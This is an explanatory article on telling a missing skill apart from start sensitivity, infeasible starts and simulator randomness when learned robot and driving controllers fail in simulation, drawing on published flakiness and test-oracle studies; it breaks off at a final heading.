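# Telling a missing skill from sensitivity to starting conditions when a learned controller fails in simulation

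## What do repeated failures in one fixed scenario show?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns what a machine observes into the machine's next action. Most research papers call it a policy. Engineers train it on examples or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. It may turn camera images into a steering angle and speed, for example, or images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. Since a bad controller can wreck a car or a robot, developers do much of their testing in simulation, where software computes how the world would respond to each action.

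Every test begins from a start, or initial state, which is the full state of the simulated world at the first moment, including every object's position and speed. At each step t, the simulator gives the controller π an observation oₜ of the current state sₜ, and the controller returns an action aₜ = π(oₜ). The simulator f then computes the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). This repeats until the task succeeds, fails or runs out of time. One execution from start to finish is a run, or rollout.

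This arrangement is a closed loop, because each action changes the next observation. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of driving benchmarks, describes the alternative, open-loop testing, as replaying recorded expert data and measuring how closely the controller imitates it. Open-loop testing requires few resources, but the controller's errors don't affect what it observes next. In a closed loop, a deviation too small to matter over four seconds can grow into a failure over a route of several minutes, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls the snowball effect. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving controllers on ordinary right-angle turns. Four of them planned the turn correctly in 86–95% of open-loop samples but passed between 9% and 68% of the turns in closed-loop simulators, depending on the controller and the simulator.

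A fixed scenario is a closed-loop test whose task, surroundings and starting conditions are the same in every run. Its near equivalent in automated vehicle testing is the "concrete scenario", which *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines as one with a single concrete value for every parameter. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) points out that this definition does not specify whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole sequence of scenes. In the fixed scenarios discussed here, the test designer fixes the starting conditions, and what follows depends on the controller.

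Suppose a controller must make a simulated two-legged walker step over a block on level ground. The walker starts every run standing still, 2.00 m from the block, and falls at the block in all 100 runs. This hypothetical set-up resembles real test environments in Gymnasium, a software library that researchers use to train and compare controllers. In Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, for instance, the walker always starts standing at the left end of the terrain with its knees slightly bent, and the run ends if its body touches the ground.

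It is tempting to conclude that the walker cannot step over blocks. The 100 falls don't support that.

### One observation, recorded a hundred times

If neither the simulator nor the controller involves any chance, the starting state determines the first observation, which determines the first action, which determines the second state, and so on until the run ends. For a given controller, the outcome is therefore a function of the starting state alone, Y(s₀), equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first run from 2.00 m shows that Y = 0 at that point. Because the next 99 runs start from the same point, they confirm that the set-up is repeatable but add no information about what the walker would do from any other start.

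Real test set-ups often come close to this. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics, is deterministic according to its *Simulation* documentation, so two copies with the same complete state produce identical results when they advance. That state includes positions, speeds, the clock, actuator activations, the forces the user applies and the solver's starting values. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which compares controllers for robot arms, uses greedy prediction, meaning that the controller always takes its highest-scoring action, with no random choice. Even a controller that draws random numbers will repeat itself if the tester restores the same seed, the number that starts the random generator's sequence.

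If the walker's 100 runs had been independent, each with the same chance p of success, then 100 failures would put p below about 3% with 95% confidence, since 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03. A single failure only puts p below 95% at the same confidence, which rules out very little. If p means the share of all starts from which the walker succeeds, even that weak bound requires the tester to have drawn the start at random. Fixed scenarios often don't meet this condition, because they stay in a test suite after someone sees a controller fail there.

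Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. In an example from *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, taking two blood samples from each rat doubles the number of samples, but the sample size is still the number of rats. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* distinguishes replication that increases the sample size from replication that only makes the evidence look stronger.

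*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that the 3,200 overlapping stretches of robot motion in its evaluation came from 4 independent ones. The worst 5% accounted for 92.6% of the total error, and all of that error came from two short passages that the evaluation had sampled repeatedly. The unit to count depends on the claim. For a claim about objects that a robot hand has never handled, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) counts objects, regardless of how many runs each received. For a claim about whether a walker can step over a block, the unit is the starting condition.

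Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two controllers on folding shirts with physical robot arms, running each controller five times from each of five starts. Overall, the controllers succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both succeeded every time from three of the starts, but mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who repeated only that fourth start would have judged two fairly good controllers to be poor.

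Success at a fixed start is equally weak evidence of skill. In the early version of the Arcade Learning Environment, a test bed of Atari video games, every game began in the same state and a given sequence of actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recounts that programs could therefore reach top scores by memorising a good sequence and ignoring the screen. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three robot-arm controllers that had scored above 90% on LIBERO, a standard benchmark whose test starts differ only slightly from the training starts. When the experimenters moved the target object, the arm often reached for where the object used to be. Success fell to zero for two of the controllers, and the third still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

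### Four explanations

The most familiar explanation for the walker's falls is a missing skill, meaning that the controller fails over a broad range of solvable starts that demand the same manoeuvre. If it never learned to lift a foot high enough, for example, it would also fall from 1.50 m and 3.00 m, although a better controller with the same legs would get across. Gao and colleagues found roughly this pattern at five road junctions, where their own controller passed fewer than one start in ten while some other controller passed at least four in five.

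Sensitivity to the start looks the same in a single scenario, although a very small change to the start can switch the outcome between success and failure. The walker may be able to step over blocks in general, but from 2.00 m its foot lands right against the block, leaving no room to swing the leg. From 2.03 m the foot would land a little further back and the leg would clear. Gao and colleagues drove each turn in one simulator from eight slightly different starts, shifting the car by half a metre, for example, or rotating it by 3°. For most of the controllers, between 23% and 41% of the turns produced passes from some starts and failures from others. On one of these turns, a tester who used only one of the eight starts would have reported either a reliable success or a reliable failure. Some physical systems also magnify tiny differences exponentially, so two nearly identical runs soon diverge.

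Alternatively, the start may be infeasible, meaning no controller with the same actions could succeed from it. If the block is too tall for the walker's legs to clear and there is no way round it, we learn nothing about the controller from its falls. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) describe a warehouse robot that repeatedly fails to deliver packages. Its route planning may be poor, or a pallet may be blocking every path. They observe that people tend to blame the robot by reflex.

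The remaining explanation is randomness in the simulator or the controller, which makes the scenario a flaky test, meaning one that gives different outcomes when rerun with the same input. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) covers three systems in which randomness enters at different points. An elevator dispatcher ran in a deterministic simulator but used a randomised search to assign the lifts. A wheeled robot's behaviour varied mainly because of its simulator and timing delays between its software components. A robot arm's controller converted random noise into movements, so the same instruction and starting conditions could lead to different actions.

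Randomness could still explain the walker's 100 failures, though it seems unlikely because every run ended the same way. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, all 100 would fail about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). And if every run used the same seed, a random controller would have drawn the same unlucky numbers each time.

The four explanations make different predictions once the tester changes something:

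| Explanation | Exact replay | Slightly moved start | Distant start, same manoeuvre | Different controller, original start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Fails again | Fails | Fails | Succeeds if it has the skill |
| Start sensitivity | Fails again | Often succeeds | Succeeds from some starts, fails from others close by | May succeed |
| Infeasible start | Fails again | Usually fails, unless a solvable start lies very near | May succeed | Fails |
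| Randomness | Outcome can change, unless the replay restores every source of chance | Outcome varies from run to run | Outcome varies, perhaps at another rate | Still varies if the simulator is the source |

Repeating exactly the same scenario can expose randomness, but no number of repeats can distinguish a missing skill from sensitivity to the starting conditions or from a start where success is impossible. Moving the start slightly reveals sensitivity. If a second controller with the same available actions succeeds from the original start, that start was feasible, but if it fails, it may just be a bad controller too. A test from a distant start must be solvable and require the same manoeuvre. For example, if a walker can go around a block, its success doesn't show that it can step over the block.

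Many standard environments vary the starting state slightly in every run. Those listed in Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* documentation add random noise to a fixed initial state. For one of them, a two-legged walker, the default noise scale is 0.005, applied to positions and velocities. Whether noise this small produces starts outside a region where the controller fails depends on the size of that region.

### Mixed causes and different repairs

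Repeated failures can have more than one cause. The walker may have a weak version of the skill that clears the block only when its stride falls just right. It would then fail from most starts, but small shifts in the start could change the outcome. Whether to call that a missing skill or start sensitivity depends on how large a share of starts fail. Mixed causes also occur in practice. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), which tested a library of learned robot-arm skills, traces some failures to a missing ability to recover from a missed grasp or a dropped object, and others to skills that began from conditions outside their demonstrations. A hand-written planner also failed on two of its drawer layouts, so the learned skills may not be the cause of those failures. Besides the turns with mixed outcomes and the junctions where one controller nearly always failed, Gao and colleagues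 found a timing defect in a simulator, which they corrected before comparing starts. The simulator cut off a calculation after 0.05 seconds of real time, so runs on a busy computer were not repeatable.

The diagnosis matters because each cause needs a different repair. Mehta and colleagues note that when a pallet blocks every path, more training will not help until somebody changes the environment. A timing defect needs a correction to the simulator, since retraining against it would fit the controller to noise. If the controller is sensitive to its starting conditions, it needs to tolerate small differences, and until it does, the test should not depend on a single starting point. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses such a test to compare simulated runs with real ones, sampling 20 starts from a 2 cm square around the measured position and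 averaging the results.

A controller that lacks a skill needs training on the manoeuvre, which can improve it a lot. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping controller that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on recorded human driving raised that to 51%. They then let the controller drive, labelled each state it reached with a path back to the human driver's line, and trained it on those labels, which raised the pass rate to 76%. They also tried to address small deviations by pushing the car off its line at junctions and training the controller on the way back. It then handled 23 of 27 turns with such a push, against 14 for a copy trained for equally long without the new data, but it did no better than the copy on undisturbed turns in any of the three simulators.

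## Does replaying the same start give the same failure?

Before developers retrain a controller, they need to know that its failure will happen again. They usually check by replaying the recorded scenario, with the start and the random seeds restored as far as possible. In some widely used driving simulators, a replay quite often ends differently from the original run, even when the tester has fixed every seed the software exposes.

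### How to replay a run

A careful replay has five steps:

1. Restore the full start, including easily missed details such as the phase of a traffic light, and the controller's memory of earlier observations, if it has one.
2. Restore the seed of every random generator. The simulator, the module that drives background traffic and the controller may each have their own.
3. Use the same software version, settings and hardware.
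4. Fix the timing. In synchronous mode, the simulator advances in fixed steps, for example of 0.05 seconds, and waits for the controller before taking the next one. In asynchronous mode it runs on regardless, so on a slow computer the controller's action arrives late.
5. Record every observation and action in both runs, and compare the whole sequences as well as the outcomes.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) took many of these precautions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They fixed the initial state of every traffic light, seeded the traffic module and ran the simulator in synchronous mode. They also fixed the type, shape and size of every other car, which CARLA otherwise picks at random. Many of their tests still gave different results from one run to the next.

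The fifth step matters because runs with the same outcome can fail in different ways. The hypothetical walker from the previous section might catch its toe on the block in one run and slip before reaching it in the next, and both would count as falls. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin wrote each run as a sequence of observations and actions (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on) and looked for the first element that differed between two runs of the same scenario. If that element is an observation, the difference began in the simulator, because the controller had behaved identically until then. If it is an action, the controller responded differently to the same observations.

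Osikowicz and colleagues found that all 220 of their scenarios in CARLA diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations. In MetaDrive, a lighter driving simulator, only 71 of 1,500 diverged. The controller was responsible for 9 of those 71, and 58 diverged at the first or second observation. They conclude that the simulator's scenario setup is usually the cause. That is plausible, but observations don't include the full state, so a difference at the second observation could also come from the first physics step.

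Their measure of how far two runs drift apart is easy to misread. It multiplies the similarities of all the observations and actions so far, each between 0 and 1, and in CARLA the product fell below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. At 20 steps per second, 12 seconds contain 480 observations and actions, so an average similarity of 99.5% is enough to produce a score that low. The measure also compares only the directions of two vectors, not their lengths, so it would not detect a controller pressing the throttle half as hard while driving straight ahead.

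A distance in metres is easier to interpret. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) logged the position of every car and pedestrian every 0.1 seconds. They computed the standard deviation of each position across repeated runs at each moment and reported the largest value. They accepted deviations of up to 1 cm, reasoning that a tolerance of 1 m could not separate a collision from a near miss and that one of 10⁻¹² m would flag trivial numerical differences.

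### Recorded actions or a live controller

A tester can switch the controller off and feed the recorded actions back into the simulator. With the actions fixed, any difference in the states must come from the simulator or from a starting state that was not fully restored. Letting the controller act again tests the whole closed loop, so a difference can also come from the controller.

The reverse test is to feed recorded observations to the controller alone and compare its actions. Amini and colleagues tested their two neural-network controllers in isolation and found no variation in the outputs. They therefore attribute the flakiness of those controllers' simulation tests to the simulator or to its exchange of data with the controller.

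A walker that fell in the original run may clear the block when its controller runs again from the same start. If replaying the recorded actions reproduces the fall exactly every time, the physics is repeatable, so the tester should check the controller's random draws, sensor noise, and delays between the controller and the simulator.

Recorded actions are informative only until the replay's state diverges from the original run's. After that, each action was chosen for a situation the walker is no longer in. The replayed walker lifts its foot at the 40th step wherever the block now is, whereas a live controller might correct a small deviation or make it worse. If the simulator is noisy and the recorded actions fail to reproduce the fall, the tester learns little about the controller.

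### Where the randomness comes from

Some randomness is deliberate. Osikowicz and colleagues give the examples of a simulated laser scanner that occasionally drops faint points, as a real one would, and background drivers who choose their manoeuvres at random. A seed can control both. Unintended randomness is harder to remove because it comes from how the computer carries out the calculation. Chance and colleagues reviewed its possible causes in game engines, which many driving simulators use for physics and graphics. The table combines their list with causes identified by Amini and colleagues and by Valle and colleagues.

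| Source | How it changes a run | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | A time step tied to the computer's speed changes the computed motion | Fix the time step |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Adding the same numbers in another order gives a slightly different sum | Keep the program, hardware and order of operations the same |
| Threads and graphics processors | Parallel tasks finish in a different order | Limit the computer's load, or tie tasks to one core |
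| Rendering | A camera image arrives late or contains added noise | Use synchronous mode and seed or remove the noise |
| Message delays | The controller acts on an older image | Make the simulator wait for each message |
| Sampled actions | The controller draws random numbers to choose a movement | Fix the controller's seed |

Chance and colleagues point out that rounding errors are repeatable, though they are often blamed for differences between runs. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 always gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) always gives 0.6. Results vary between runs only if something changes the order of the additions, as parallel processing can.

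Chance and colleagues ran six traffic scenarios in CARLA 1,000 times each to measure the effect of the computer's load, while other programs took up to 95% of the processors' capacity. The cars followed fixed waypoints, so no learned controller drove them. When a car hit a pedestrian, positions deviated by up to 59 cm across runs. When the researchers kept the load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision, the deviation stayed within 1 cm in every scenario. Scenarios with only pedestrians were repeatable to less than a billionth of a millimetre at any load. In earlier trials with CARLA's underlying game engine, settings intended to make it more deterministic made no significant difference.

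### Varying one seed at a time

If the outcome varies, a tester can look for the source by controlling the simulator's seed and the controller's seed separately. This gives four batches of runs, all from the same start:

| | Controller seed fixed | Controller seed varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator seed fixed** | Any variation comes from sources that no seed controls, such as threads and delays | Additional variation comes from the controller's random draws |
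| **Simulator seed varied** | Additional variation comes from programmed randomness, such as sensor noise or traffic | All sources act together |

Suppose the walker falls in 20 of 20 runs with both seeds fixed, and in 20 of 20 when only the simulator's seed varies. It falls in 13 of 20 when only the controller's seed varies, and in 12 of 20 when both vary. The controller's random draws therefore determine whether the walker clears the block, and the original seed was unlucky. A much lower count when both seeds varied would have suggested that the two kinds of randomness interact, for instance because a noisy observation matters only in combination with certain draws.

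The simulator's seed often determines the start as well. MetaDrive uses it by default to place the other cars, so changing it would change the scenario. To keep the same start, the tester has to save it and change the seed only after restoring it. Fixing the controller's seed guarantees the same random numbers but not the same actions, because the observations may differ.

### How common flaky tests are

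Amini and colleagues scored each run by how close the car came to violating a requirement, using measures such as its smallest distance to another car. The soft flakiness of a test is the spread of these scores f₁, …, fₙ over n runs of the same input:

SF = max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ)

A test is hard flaky if some scores fall on the passing side of the threshold and others on the failing side. If a car passes a cyclist at 2.0 m in one run and 2.5 m in the next, and both distances are safe, the test is soft flaky but not hard flaky.

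They ran 1,000 random tests ten times each in four set-ups, and 100 tests ten times each in a fifth, slower one. The table gives the highest rate for any single requirement. A test counts as soft flaky only if its spread exceeded 5% of the largest spread in that set-up.

| Simulator and surroundings | What drives the car | Soft flaky | Hard flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, town with traffic | Built-in autopilot | 65% | 16% |
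| CARLA, town with traffic | Pylot: several neural networks and a conventional controller | 23% | 6% |
| CARLA, town with traffic | Transfuser: one neural network (100 tests) | 98% | 40% |
| BeamNG, town with traffic | Built-in autopilot | 68% | 74% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | Built-in autopilot | 13% | 1% |

The paper's summary gives a soft flakiness range of 4% to 68%, which excludes the highest Transfuser results. BeamNG's hard rate can exceed its soft rate because repeated runs can differ by less than the 5% cut-off and still fall on both sides of the pass threshold.

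A built-in autopilot had the highest hard rate, so flaky tests are not limited to external neural-network controllers. The controller still seems to matter, since Transfuser's results varied much more than Pylot's in the same simulator. Amini and colleagues suspect that a single network passes small differences between images directly to the steering, while Pylot's conventional controller corrects some of them, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, a high flaky rate partly reflects a sensitive controller, because the simulator supplies only the small disturbance.

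Excluding flaky tests keeps a dataset clean, but someone investigating a failure would lose evidence. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and that its dataset excludes them. Two of the Amini team watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests and found physically impossible events in only one. In 11 others, a car suddenly became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences between runs, and some of these tests ended in a collision in one run but not in another.

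Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of their 220 CARLA scenarios ten times with TransFuser++, a more recent neural-network controller, and found 96 of them (43.6%) flaky. Their earlier study, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), put the share at just over 31%. In MetaDrive, with a different controller and simpler scenarios, only 3 of 1,000 were flaky. These rates are not directly comparable with Amini's hard flakiness, because Osikowicz and colleagues call a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changes between runs. A scenario in which the car always crashes, but sometimes once and sometimes twice, therefore counts as flaky.

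One of the flakiest scenarios tested produced six different results in ten runs. In this scenario, a car in the next lane cuts in front of the controller's car. In one replay, the other car accelerated ahead before cutting in, and the crash was severe enough to end the trip. In another, the other car was still behind when it cut in, and the controller's car recovered from a gentler collision and finished the route. A tester who had seen only the first run might have concluded that the controller can't handle cut-ins.

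### How many reruns are enough?

A controller that fails half the time from a given start has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of failing five replays in a row. Five straight failures are therefore decent evidence that the controller fails more often than not from that start, but poor evidence that it always fails, because a controller that fails 90% of the time would still fail all five replays 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

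An exact binomial upper bound gives the highest success rate still consistent with the data at a given confidence level. For x successes in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which the probability of x or fewer successes is exactly 5%. With no successes, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
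| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One success in ten runs raises the upper bound on the success rate from 26% to 39%. It also proves that the controller can succeed from this start, a possibility that no number of failures could have ruled out.

The bound requires independent runs, which the walker's 100 identical falls were not, so the seeds must vary or the set-up must have some other source of chance. Runs in one batch on an overloaded computer may also share the same delays. Running them at different times and on different machines makes independence more plausible, but any differences between the machines then affect the results too.

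Detecting flakiness can take more runs than testers expect. Amini and colleagues checked how many of the tests that proved soft flaky over ten runs could be identified with fewer. Two runs were enough to identify 37% of them for CARLA's autopilot, 44% for Pylot and 71% for BeamNG's autopilot. Four runs were enough for 66%, 70% and 90%, respectively. To reduce the need for repeated runs, they also trained classifiers to predict flakiness from a test's settings and the scores of a single run. At least 89% of the tests the classifiers flagged were flaky, and they flagged at least 76% of the flaky tests, but each simulator and controller pair needed its own classifier.

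Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. This finds common flakiness, but a scenario that departs from its usual result in one run out of ten would look stable 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Detecting rarer deviations takes far more runs. In an initial trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by about 10 cm or more. At that rate, there is roughly a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation in 100 runs.

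### Cutting a failing input down

Even a failure that recurs reliably may be hard to understand if it comes after a long run. Delta debugging, a method by Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, shortens a failing input automatically. It splits the input into parts, then tests each part alone and the input without that part. If a smaller version still fails, it continues with that version, and if none does, it splits the input more finely. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear. The result is not always the shortest failing input, because removing several elements together might leave a shorter input that still fails.

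The original method tests each shortened input only once. In a flaky system, a shortened input might pass by luck, so the method would keep parts it could have removed. The input might also fail for an unrelated reason, and the method would then discard the real cause.

Valle and colleagues replaced the single run with a statistical comparison. In the basic version of their method, they run the original input repeatedly, 30 times by default, group the failures by type and select the most common group. They then run each shortened candidate 30 times and accept it if it meets two conditions. First, the odds of the selected failure under the original input must be at most 1.68 times the odds under the candidate. For example, if the original failed in this way in 15 of 30 runs, a candidate with 12 such failures is acceptable and one with 11 is not. Second, a statistical test must find no significant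 difference between the original's failures and the candidate's on measured features. With few failures to compare, this test could easily miss a real difference.

Because 30 simulations per candidate take a long time, a faster version screens most candidates with a single run. It postpones the full check and goes back to an earlier input if the check fails. A third version first tries cutting at pauses, such as moments when no lift is moving.

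Their wheeled robot, for example, has a route of 20 waypoints and leaves the track at the 17th. The method drops the last three waypoints and starts the robot at the 9th, and it still leaves the track. It also leaves the track when started from the 13th, but not from the 15th. The method then puts one waypoint back, which gives a short stretch from the 14th to the 17th. The shortened test sets the robot's position and heading at the new starting point instead of having it drive there, so strictly speaking this is a new start. If the failure recurs, the earlier part of the route was not necessary for it.

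Valle and colleagues tested the method on the elevator dispatcher, wheeled robot and robot arm from the previous section. The elevator inputs were full days of real traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The table shows average results for the third version, with 30 runs per check.

| System | Inputs | Reduction in time to failure | Runs in which the shortened input reproduced the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
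| Elevator dispatcher | Six full-day passenger records | 83–96% | 95–100% |
| Wheeled robot | Three circuits | 60–84% | 93–100% |
| Robot arm | Three long tasks | 93% | 75–99% |

The arm's three tasks share the same figure because the search reached the smallest number of actions it was allowed to keep.

Valle and colleagues report that the shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals in every case. They argue that each extra step is another opportunity for random variation to push the run off course, so a shorter run has fewer ways to miss the failure. This explanation fits the gradual drift that Osikowicz's team measured, but the experiments did not isolate the effect. The acceptance rule may also contribute, because it rejects candidates that fail much less often than the original but never rejects one for failing more often.

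Using fewer runs per check saves time but can produce shortened inputs that reproduce the failure less reliably. On one of the robot's circuits, inputs found with 10 runs per check reproduced the failure only 56% of the time on average, compared with 100% for those found with 30 runs. With 30 runs per check, searches took three to seven hours on average, depending on the circuit. The researchers tried 50 runs per check but dropped that setting because a search could take more than a day.

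### What a perfect replay leaves open

If every replay matches the original exactly, the tester can rule out uncontrolled randomness under those settings. But a deterministic simulator also repeats its own errors exactly. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping controller in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three bends. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Replaying the run in only one simulator could not have revealed this disagreement.

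Sorokin and colleagues also found that many failures did not recur across simulators. When they searched with one simulator at a time, on average only 47% of the failures recurred in other simulators. Searching with two simulators together raised the share to 70%. They treat a failure that occurs in all three simulators as a genuine defect of the controller. That is a reasonable working rule, but such a failure can also come from simplifications that the simulators share. A start from which no controller could succeed, such as one that sends the car into a bend too fast, would also lead to failure in every accurate simulator.

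## Could any controller have succeeded from that start?

Before blaming the controller for a recurring failure, a tester needs evidence that another controller with the same available actions could have succeeded from the same start.

In software testing, a rule or procedure for deciding whether any controller could have succeeded is called a test oracle. Exact oracles are practical only for small or simple tasks. Most published oracles are one-sided, meaning they prove the controller at fault in some cases and leave the others undecided.

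### The gap between a controller and the best possible one

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, gave the question a precise form. They write V^π(s) for the value that controller π achieves from start s, and V∗(s) for the best value that any controller could achieve from there. The start is a bug in π if the two differ:

|V^π(s) − V∗(s)| > 0

The value can be any measure of performance, such as the number of steps to the goal. For a pass-or-fail task it is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, which leaves three possibilities:

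| V^π(s) | V∗(s) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The controller succeeds |
| 0 | 1 | The controller fails but another could succeed, so the start is a bug |
| 0 | 0 | The start is infeasible |

Steinmetz and colleagues point out that earlier work on testing such systems checked only whether V^π(s) = 0, which does not distinguish between the last two rows.

The better controller only has to be better from this one start. A fixed list of movements that carries the hypothetical walker over the block from 2.00 m is enough to make V∗(s) = 1, even if the same list would topple the walker from any other start. The definition also applies to the whole run, so it can be met even when the controller's first action is good, as long as something goes wrong later that another controller would have avoided.

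### Why an estimate is not enough

Running the controller gives V^π(s). Finding V∗(s) is much harder because it requires solving the task optimally from s. Even for a pass-or-fail task, the tester has to decide whether any solution exists, which is the planning problem. Developers often train a controller because planning is too slow, so computing V∗(s) exactly tends to be impractical for those tasks.

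Planning researchers have many quick ways to bound V∗(s). An optimistic bound, which is never worse than the true value, usually comes from ignoring some difficulty of the task. Any solution already found gives a pessimistic bound, since the best solution must be at least as good.

An optimistic calculation can prove that a start is infeasible, but not that it is solvable. For the walker, such a calculation might ignore balance. If the foot can't reach over the block even then, no controller could have succeeded from that start. If the foot can reach over, the start may still be infeasible, because the walker also has to stay upright.

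Costs work the same way. Suppose a controller takes 12 steps to reach a goal and an optimistic bound is 7. The best solution might take anywhere from 7 to 12 steps, so the controller may have wasted nothing. A known solution of 10 steps shows that the shortfall is at least 2 steps. In general, if a pessimistic bound H(s) is better than V^π(s), the shortfall is at least |V^π(s) − H(s)|. Steinmetz and colleagues show that this is the only way bounds can confirm a bug. They also prove that comparing the start with a second one, using the same bounds, confirms nothing new.

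So the tester needs a better solution, or some other reason to be sure one exists. One such reason is that every action can be undone. A robot that has wandered from a solvable start into an awkward position can then go back and begin again, so the awkward position is solvable too. A robot arm that has moved a cup can often move it back, but the walker cannot reverse a fall.

Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural-network controllers on ten kinds of planning puzzle, from starts generated by short random sequences of moves. In seven kinds, every move could be undone, so any failure was avoidable. The controllers solved every start in one of these and failed on some starts in the other six. The remaining three kinds had dead ends, or seemed to, so the researchers wrote an exact solvability check for each. Of the starts where the controllers failed in these three, only 1.1%, 4.6% and 0% were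 solvable. Blaming the controller for every failure would therefore have been right in the seven kinds with reversible moves, but wrong more than 95% of the time in the other three.

### Searching for a solution

The testing tool AIProbe, by Mehta and colleagues, uses a planner that is independent of the controller. The planner may take the same actions but has no access to the controller's model of the world. It can only feed a sequence of actions to the simulator and look at the resulting state. The procedure runs as follows:

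1. Generate 10,000 tasks, each with its own surroundings, start and goal, spread over the range of possible settings.
2. Divide the range of each attribute, such as a horizontal position, into 100 bins. Add up the number of bins between the current state and the goal.
3. Draw several random action sequences with that many actions, and run them in the simulator.
4. Repeat the search from the state that each sequence reaches. If a sequence ends in a crash or another forbidden state, go back one step and try a different path.
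5. Stop at the goal or at a set depth. If the search has found no plan, run a breadth-first search, which tries every short sequence of actions before any longer one.
6. Run the controller on the tasks that the planner solved, and count each failure as an agent error. Count the tasks without a plan as environment errors.

On a 32 by 32 grid, for example, a start at (32, 23) and a goal at (13, 2) are 59 bins apart in one direction and 65 in the other, so the planner draws sequences of 124 actions. Only 40 of these need to be forward moves, which leaves 84 for turns and detours.

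In the simplest domain, Lava, an agent must cross such a grid without stepping on lava, which could cover anything from none of the squares to all of them. On average, 6,815 of the 10,000 tasks were infeasible, and an agent with an accurate model made no errors on the other 3,185. Counting the infeasible tasks as failures would give this agent a failure rate of 68%.

The result is less impressive as a test of the oracle because the sound agent is also a planner with a correct model, so the experiment mostly shows that two planners agree about a small puzzle. The other domains use trained neural networks. In one, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In another, called ACAS Xu, one aircraft must avoid another. For every domain, Mehta and colleagues also made three defective agents: one without an important input, one trained or planned with a faulty reward (the score it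 tries to maximise), and one with both defects. The table shows averages over ten sets of 10,000 tasks.

| Domain | Solvable | Judged infeasible | Errors: original agent | Errors: missing input | Errors: faulty reward | Errors: both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
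| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |

In ACAS Xu, the defective agents made fewer errors than the original. Mehta and colleagues found in the logs that these agents flew faster and covered more distance, which kept them clear of collisions. That explanation is reasonable. An agent error is a failure on a solvable task, so the error count doesn't measure how well the agent was designed. A tester who used these counts to find the agent with the design defect would have picked the original.

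Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. For the original ACAS Xu agent, it gives both 53.7 and 483.0 as the total number of failures, and 262.7 as the number of failures on solvable tasks. Failures on solvable tasks can't exceed total failures, so the 53.7 must come from a different test or be a mistake. In Lava, the three defective agents have identical averages to the decimal place. This may be genuine, since an agent that can't detect lava and one that has no reason to avoid it would both take the shortest route. But the paper also gives 6,815 total failures for every Lava agent, sound or defective. If the defective agents failed 2,138 solvable tasks on top of those, their total should be about 8,953. The method doesn't depend on these figures, but they are too unreliable for fine comparisons between agents.

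Mehta and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to write tasks that an agent would probably fail. The sound Lava agent failed 8,793 of its 10,000 tasks. Since this agent had not failed any solvable task before, most of the new tasks were probably infeasible. Any search for failures that doesn't check feasibility risks finding mostly impossible tasks, because they are the easiest way to make a controller fail.

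### What a failed search proves

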